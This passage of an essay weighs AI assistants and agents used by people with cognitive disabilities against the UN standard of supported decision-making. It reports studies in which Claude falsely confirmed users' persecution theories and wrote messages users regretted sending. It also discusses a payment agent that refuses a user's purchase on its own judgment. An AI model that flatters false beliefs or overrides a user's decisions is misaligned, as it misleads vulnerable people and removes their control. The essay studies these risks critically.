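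### AI as a "cognitive partner"

A generative AI system could make a table like this for almost any decision, in whatever words Ruth finds easiest. Hadar Souval and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Perceptions*, propose that such systems act as a "cognitive partner", or copilot, for people with cognitive disabilities. The system would help them budget, manage schedules and find their way around a city, and would advise them in awkward social situations, such as how to respond when someone mocks them. The paper is theoretical and reports no test with users.

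They describe it mainly as a translator with three jobs. It would explain the outside world to the person, for example by simplifying an official letter. It would help the person and others understand each other in conversation. It would also help the person understand their own thoughts, emotions and needs.

The first job is the easiest to check, because Ruth's brother can compare a simplified lease with the original. In a conversation, Ruth may notice a mistake when the landlord's reply makes no sense. The third job is the riskiest. If an AI system tells Ruth that she is anxious about moving, nobody can look up whether this is true, and she may become anxious because she was told so. Skowron had the same worry about carers' questions, and it is greater with software that could ask every day.

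Hadar Souval and colleagues name several risks, including biased training data, loss of privacy, and doubt about who owns a decision an AI system has made. They also fear that as machines get better at imitating human thought, society will expect more of people and exclude those who fall short. To guide developers, they adapt an existing set of 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, calling for human backup by default when something goes seriously wrong.

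It also tells developers to treat caregivers and relatives as part of the system, and to update the user's profile and access settings "based on feedback from the environment". The second instruction fits badly with Article 12. Access settings determine who can watch and influence Ruth's choices, so she should approve any change that other people suggest before it is made.

### Stereotypes in AI models

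Bias is the best-documented risk. Hadar Souval and her co-authors cite a study in which 56 people with various disabilities tried a language model in 19 focus groups. The model often portrayed disabled people as passive, sad and lonely, and repeatedly mentioned wheelchairs while neglecting other disabilities.

A larger study focused on intellectual disability. Special Olympics' *Is AI Fair?* (2026) describes how the organization and Oregon State University had five popular AI models write 25,000 short stories about everyday situations. Half were about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate*. The characters crossed streets, went to stores or worked at jobs. Those with intellectual disabilities were more dependent, more closely supervised and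 less involved in decisions. The models tended to make them younger even when the researchers had given no age. In some cases, the stories about them were over 100 times more likely to have a paternalistic tone.

The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo, one of the five models they tested, to rate the stories, and it may share the biases it was meant to detect. That model dates from 2023, so newer ones may do better. Some of the difference could be accurate, because people with intellectual disabilities do, on average, get more help than other people. But accuracy can't explain why the characters became younger, or why the tone was so often paternalistic. Renee Manfredi, an athlete from Hawaii who commented on the results for Special Olympics, said, "Yes, I may need more support, but I am also more than that."

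Stereotypes can enter an AI model's advice as well as its stories. *The Ethical Algorithm*, an article about AI in the lives of people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, gives an example in which a model suggested topics for someone's planning meeting. It first suggested acting classes, open mic nights and a community arts program. When the prompt also included assessment data, a diagnosis of cerebral palsy and the use of a wheelchair, it suggested safeguards, care and staffing instead. A single example proves little, especially because assessment data are often written in clinical language that a model may simply continue.

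If this happens regularly, however, it is a serious problem for support. Ruth knows her brother disapproves when he tells her an apartment is too expensive, but if an AI model never mentions the acting class, she has nothing to disagree with. Telling the model about her disability may get her plainer language but also fewer options. Until developers fix this, it seems safer for her to describe the help she needs, such as short sentences and one question at a time, without mentioning her diagnosis.

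### Better results and own choices

Studies of actual use are few and small, and most measure whether a person completed a task. Devine, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Case Analysis of AI's Role in Action Plan Development for College Students*, tested generative AI with students who have intellectual disabilities. The students turned personal goals into SMART plans (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). The study used an A-B-A-B design, in which students work without the AI, then with it, and then repeat both phases, so researchers can see whether results change with the tool. The AI improved the plans immediately and significantly. The conference abstract gives no scores or number of participants.

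The researchers also found that students stopped needing help with what to write and instead needed help with copying and pasting. They present this as progress, and the students did become more independent with the technology. But the students may have stopped needing help with ideas because the AI supplied them. Suppose a student types that he wants a job, and the AI writes a plan to apply to three supermarkets by the end of March. This is a good SMART plan, but he may have wanted to work with animals. A score for plan quality would not reflect this. Researchers could ask students about their goals before they use the AI, and then check how closely the plan matches their answers.

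Another limitation is that the result is not evidence of the skill-building that the UN committee wants from support. The design shows an effect only if the plans get worse again when the AI is taken away, so the improvement probably depended on having the tool. That dependence is not an objection to the tool, since people also rely on glasses indefinitely.

Senette (2026), in *Interacting with Alexa*, followed one Italian woman with Down syndrome for nine months as she used Amazon's voice assistant at home. She used an older kind of Alexa that treats each request separately and isn't built on a large language model. She had given up on a tablet because the menus frustrated her, but she kept using Alexa, mostly for music. The share of commands she had to repeat after a failure fell from about 20% to under 10%. Alexa also gave her reminders, such as to put on her glasses before going out,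 and she carried out 1,280 of the 1,350 that called for action. She took her medication all 270 times Alexa reminded her, compared with an estimated 50% of the time when a caregiver did.

This is a very good result for her health, even though the estimate of how often she took her medicine before is rough, but it measures compliance. It does not show whether she wanted the reminders or what would have happened if she had refused them. A parent in another study described a son who decided to stop taking his medicine. His family found out only when a doctor saw dangerous test results. A log of completed reminders would show his refusal as a failure. He may have understood the danger and chosen to stop, or he may not have understood it, and someone would have to talk to him to find out.

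The woman in Senette's study also grew attached to the device. She called it "my Alexa", said good morning and good night to it, and worried that relatives who used it would change how it behaved. Exchanges like these made up 10 to 16% of her use each month. Her affection probably made the reminders more welcome, which is fine when the reminder is about glasses but would matter more if the same voice recommended products. Under the prosthesis account, supporters should keep their personality out of the person's thinking, so even the friendly tone would be objectionable. But she would probably have stopped using a system she disliked, as happened with the tablet.

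### What parents know

For *What's going to happen after I'm gone?*, Tyshka, Macklem-Zabel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 parents from 13 families about their adult children with intellectual and developmental disabilities, who were 20 to 46 years old and preparing to live more independently. The parent whose son stopped his medicine was one of them. Most parents tried to do things with their children rather than for them, but took over when a task was dangerous, too difficult or too slow. One mother said her family takes over when they want to get out of the door quickly.

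Parents gradually replaced physical help with spoken prompts, and spoken prompts with a calendar or checklist. Some let mistakes happen on purpose. One parent wanted AI that would detect when her son had learned a step, stop prompting him for it and move on to something harder. Tyshka and colleagues agree, and argue that designers should measure growth as well as completed tasks and should not treat every departure from the usual method as an error. The families also repeated questions in case an answer reflected "recency bias", the tendency to pick the last option, rather than a preference. A voice assistant reading out two hotels would also have to repeat the question, perhaps with the order reversed.

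The researchers would like technology to record what parents know before their children move out, including their routines, the prompts that work and the signs that something is wrong. This could spare people a long wait while support workers learn these things. One worker took six months to find out that a man was left-handed. But parents can also be wrong about their children. One was surprised to learn that their son could cook a pizza in the oven. A system that had recorded the parent's earlier opinion might have kept him from using the oven in his new home too. The researchers acknowledge that they did not interview the adults themselves and do not yet know who would own such a record or how anyone would correct it. Under Article 12, the adult would need to be able to see, change and refuse the record.

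### Measuring self-determination

Some older tools have been studied for their effects on choice. *Technologies to support self-determination for people with intellectual disability and ASD* (Laronze, Landuran and N'Kaoua, 2025) describes two that the research group designed or adapted, neither of which uses generative AI. The first, "It's my life! I choose it", helps people plan their future. It begins with exercises on what a choice is, asks about the user's life so far and what matters to them, and then turns to plans for housing, work, relationships and leisure. This order makes sense because users think about their values before anyone helps them write a plan. Adults with Down syndrome had richer plans after using the tool, and reported more self-determination and less worry.

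The second is a home system with sensors, reminders and simplified email. Over six months, people with intellectual disabilities who had it at home improved more in self-determination, self-esteem and home skills than a control group who played games on a tablet. The control group makes this stronger evidence than the before-and-after results for the planning tool. But both studies relied largely on how people felt about their lives, and someone can feel in charge while choosing from a list that omits the option she would have liked best.

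## AI advisors and agents for any user

Most people who take advice from AI use a general assistant rather than a tool made for people with disabilities, but a general assistant can also support or replace their decisions. Bioethicists have proposed using language models to help patients decide and to predict what patients would have decided, two uses that fall on opposite sides of Article 12's distinction between supported and substitute decision-making.

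### Helping a patient decide

Nobody would buy a house after one short talk with the estate agent, yet patients often consent to treatment after a single conversation with their doctor. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, a proposal from Oxford's Uehiro Institute, use this comparison to argue that patients need more "scaffolding", their word for the people and tools that help someone think a decision through. A language model would supply some of it, in four steps:

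1. The doctor talks with the patient about her goals and values, and introduces the system.
2. She puts her questions to a clinically validated AI application, at home and for as long as she likes. It explains the treatment and helps her work out how her values apply to it.
3. The application sends the doctor a report on what she asked, what worried her and what she may not have understood.
4. The doctor goes over those points with her and confirms her consent.

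Suppose Ruth tells the application that she wants to stay independent. She could mean walking to the market again, or not relying on her brother for weeks after a knee operation. The application could ask her which matters more.

The main objection is that such questions may steer the patient. For example, if the application asks about longevity before quality of life, or the reverse, the order may suggest how to trade one against the other before she has made up her mind. Patients may also defer to a computer because it seems more objective than they are. Allen and colleagues reply that doctors can't avoid framing either, and that gifts from drug companies and fees for each procedure influence doctors in ways that are hard to trace. A hospital can at least audit a model, for instance by checking whether it gives survival rates for one treatment and death rates for another.

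This is a good reply if someone with no stake in the result does the audit. A hospital that earns more from surgery would be a poor choice of auditor. A biased model would also affect every patient who used it, not just one doctor's patients.

To test whether the application steers patients, Allen and colleagues would check whether a patient's choice fits the values she expressed earlier, whether she sticks to it on reflection, and whether she can explain it in her own terms. The earlier values should come from the doctor's notes on the first conversation, since the application may have shaped anything she said later. Comparing patients who used the application with those who didn't would not settle the question, because good support should change some decisions too.

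*Consent-GPT*, a paper on handing consent conversations over to chatbots, describes early studies in which patients spent longer on consent with an AI system, while their satisfaction and knowledge of the procedure stayed high. With one AI consent agent, Gia, the time from referral to completed consent fell by 11 days. These results don't show whether patients chose what they wanted.

The report to the doctor would also flag signs that the patient lacks the capacity to consent. Like a website's questions about its terms, this flag helps the patient if it prompts a clearer explanation, but it becomes a hidden capacity test if the doctor then asks someone else for consent.

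### Predicting what a patient would choose

Scaffolding can't help Jack once he is unconscious. In many places a relative or friend would then decide by substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A systematic review it cites found that surrogates get the factual question wrong in about a third of cases.

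In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical predictor to improve on this. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their treatment preferences and match the patient to respondents similar in traits such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that the predictor would treat Jack as an average of people like him and ignore his own reasons.

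Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, tried to meet that objection by fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on text specific to the patient, so that it would predict how Jack himself would answer.

The title of *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* states a dilemma for this predictor, nicknamed "P4", that might apply to Jack. Yolanda and Michael can read any emails he wrote about ventilators, but if he wrote only about work and football, the model has little relevant information. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the predictor's proposers answer every published criticism they knew of. They accept that some have weight but deny that any is a reason not to develop it.

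The dilemma is probably too simple, since a model might find a pattern in thousands of messages that no friend has time to read. But this is a guess, and nobody had formally tested such a predictor when Earp and colleagues proposed it. Their later defense still describes what it would do "if realized". In a fairly simple first test, healthy volunteers could answer questions about hypothetical treatments, and researchers could compare how accurately the model and the volunteers' relatives predict those answers.

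Even an accurate predictor would fit Article 12 only in part, because it estimates the preferences a patient held when last autonomous. If Jack has advanced dementia and keeps pulling out a feeding tube, he is expressing something now, and the UN committee wants others to make significant efforts to understand it before they rely on a best interpretation. The model would also have nothing to learn from for people who have never written much, including many of those for whom the committee designed that standard. The predictor therefore seems most useful as one more piece of evidence for Jack's friends to weigh, and using it instead of asking him seems hardest to defend.

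### What general assistants do

Neither proposal describes how people use AI today. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic. A small AI model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for their potential to distort users' beliefs, replace users' value judgments or take over actions that depend on users' values. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard with only four levels.

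Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two were less common, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common where decisions were personal, appearing in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on healthcare, compared with under 1% for software development. The overall rate is low partly because many people use Claude to write code.

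Claude most often took over users' actions by writing complete scripts. Users asked what to say to a partner or an ex, received the exact words and sometimes a time to send them, answered "perfect", and came back for the next message. Sharma and colleagues write that users "appear" to follow these scripts because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards. In one group of about 50 cases, users reported sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately, a typical comment being "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs of such misdirected action in only 0.018% of conversations, but most people who regret a message probably don't go back and tell the chatbot.

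They also examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which users had acted against their own values got a much lower share. A company that trained its assistant on approval alone could therefore reward the pattern before users came to regret it. The one preference model they tested (a model that scores answers during training) neither encouraged nor discouraged the pattern much.

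A script that someone asks for isn't undue influence as the UN committee defines it, because it involves no fear, threat or deception. It may even be ordinary support. If Ruth has decided to complain about her heating, a letter in her name helps her communicate. If she asks what she should want from her landlord and sends whatever comes back, she has handed over the decision, but the definition still doesn't cover it. The distorted beliefs come closer to meeting the definition. In some severe cases, Claude told users that their theories of persecution were "CONFIRMED". False confirmation like this arguably qualifies if deception can be unintentional.

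The committee was worried about supporters who bully or cheat, and its definition doesn't cover a helper who does too much and is thanked for it. Its aim of building people's skills is a better standard for judging such a helper, though scholars disagree about how much lost skill matters. Allen and colleagues recall that in Plato's *Phaedrus* Socrates feared writing would weaken memory, and they answer that writing was worth the loss. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the same passage, arguing that writing replaced one skill but AI can replace judgment itself. Unlike a book, AI can also learn its user's habits, and its makers often profit from heavier use.

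Margondai and colleagues theorize that people who delegate enough decisions will find it hard to resume making them, and may stop wanting to. Their evidence includes a study in which doctors, after months of routine AI assistance, found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it. They concede that the evidence as a whole is inconclusive. If the theory is correct, people who can no longer manage without a supporter would gain little from the right to dismiss one.

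In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (August 2026) had GPT-4.1 play seven caregivers who had just learned of a relative's dementia diagnosis. Each simulated caregiver talked to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2, and GPT-5.4 judged the 28 conversations. The four advisors produced between 1.79 and 3.26 words for every word from the caregiver, and their replies averaged about 280 to 590 words. They also tended to offer solutions before exploring the situation. On average, Mistral did this 4.29 times per conversation, GPT-4.1 once, and the other two 0.71 times.

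This isn't undue influence either, since the judge rated how much the models frustrated caregivers' autonomy at 2.1 for Mistral and below 1.3 for the others, on a scale from 1 to 7. Talking more than the other person isn't always a fault, and Ruth's brother does it whenever he explains a lease. Offering solutions early is a bigger problem, because an advisor who hasn't found out what someone wants can follow her will and preferences only by luck. Ruth would also struggle with replies of several hundred words, even on a good day. The study used no human caregivers, only one AI judge, and models that newer ones have since replaced, so it is better evidence of a common habit than of how today's assistants rank.

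### Instructions, will and preferences

The companies that train these assistants can set a different standard. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a revision of the document describing how the company wants its models to behave. Under the revision, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that. One of its five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

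This is close to Article 12, since both standards start from what the person has expressed and neither lets a helper simply substitute his own idea of what is good for her. They differ on when the helper may interpret what she wants. The UN committee treats interpretation as a last resort, while OpenAI wants its models to use past conversations, memories and other context all the time. That is often helpful, because Ruth shouldn't have to mention her knee whenever she books a hotel. But if she asks for a room on the third floor, the assistant should mention the stairs and then book it, even if its memory suggests that she would prefer the ground floor.

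Instructions are also a poor guide to a user's wishes when they come from somebody else. If Ruth's brother stands over her while she types, her message reflects his wishes. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those, and users direct the work within both. A bank that builds an advisor on an OpenAI model can therefore limit what Ruth may ask of it, while a human supporter should take his direction from Ruth. Article 12 calls for safeguards against such conflicts of interest, but the Model Spec is a company's own policy and gives her no court or independent authority to appeal to.

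OpenAI also tells its models to minimize harm, which may conflict with the right to take risks. An assistant that declines to help with a risky plan doesn't take away Ruth's legal capacity, because she can still carry out the plan without it. The conflict is sharper when an AI agent controls the payment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An agent faces a difficult case when it suspects its user is being cheated.

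### An agent that blocks gift cards

Suppose a man calls Jack, says he works for the bank's fraud team, and tells Jack to move his savings into gift cards tonight because they are in danger. Jack tells the AI agent that handles his payments to buy $2,000 worth of gift cards. The agent classifies the call as a scam and refuses.

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give a tool like this as an example of justified paternalism. They illustrate the idea with a man so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto a downtown train when he wants to go uptown. His friend pulls him off. Interference like this is justified under four conditions:

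- The helper knows what the person would choose if he were well informed and thinking about what he values.
- The person is unaware of a fact that would change his choice.
- The helper has no way to inform him in time.
- The interference does not burden him more than the mistake would.

The gift-card agent has trouble meeting the third condition, because it can nearly always show Jack a warning first. It would meet the condition only if he were too frightened to take the warning in. London and Heidari offer a better defense, that the user sets the tool up himself, when calm, to stop something specific he can foresee, and that the restriction is narrow and short. On that description, the agent is mostly carrying out a decision Jack has already made. They would otherwise keep paternalism to a minimum, since helpers are often wrong about what someone values.

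The details decide whether such an agent supports Jack or replaces him. Neither the UN committee nor London and Heidari apply the three marks of substitution to this tool. Extending them to it gives the following results, where "his rule" might be "no gift cards over $100 on a day when a stranger has called me":

| Version of the agent | Jack can switch it off | Jack cannot switch it off |
|---|---|---|
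| Jack installed it, and it follows his rule | No marks | Arguably loss of capacity |
| Jack installed it, and it follows its own view of his good | Best interests | Best interests, arguably loss of capacity |
| Yolanda installed it against his will, and it follows his rule | Forced appointment | Forced appointment, arguably loss of capacity |
| Yolanda installed it against his will, and it follows its own view of his good | Forced appointment, best interests | Forced appointment, best interests, arguably loss of capacity |

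It is only arguable that Jack has lost capacity, because software doesn't change his legal position. If he buys gift cards in a shop with cash, they are his. But if the agent controls all his accounts, he has in practice lost the power to make this purchase tonight.

One mark is enough to count as substitution, so on a strict reading only the version in the top left corner is clearly support. That seems too strict for the version below it, because if Jack chose an agent that uses its own judgment and he can overrule it with a tap, its refusal works more like strong advice. The off switch helps less when Yolanda installed the agent, since Jack may not know it is there. London and Heidari describe a similar case, in which someone installs a system to monitor a person whose safety they care about more than the person does. They call this unjustified paternalism, even if the motive is kind.

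The hardest case is in the top right corner, where Jack wrote the rule and now wants to cancel it. The committee lets people give instructions for later, but it also lets them end support at any time. If Jack can switch the agent off at once, the man on the phone will tell him to do so. If the agent stays on until it judges that Jack is thinking clearly, it is testing his mental capacity, and he might fail because he is upset or his illness makes him repeat himself.

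Jack could avoid both problems by choosing a delay in advance, say until nine the next morning. The delay would be the same whatever state he was in, so nobody would have to assess him. The agent would tell him why it was waiting and suggest that he call Yolanda, who helps him with money. If he still wanted the gift cards at nine, he would get them. His permission for the delay should lapse every few months unless he renews it. To satisfy the non-domination account, the company that runs the agent must also be unable to change the rule without his consent.

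This still breaks the committee's rule, since Jack wants to end the support tonight and can't. But he also gave the earlier instruction, and waiting a night doesn't permanently defeat either wish. The compromise seems acceptable for gift cards because a real present can nearly always wait until morning. Jack's permission should cover only gift cards, since some other purchases can't wait, such as a taxi away from a violent partner.
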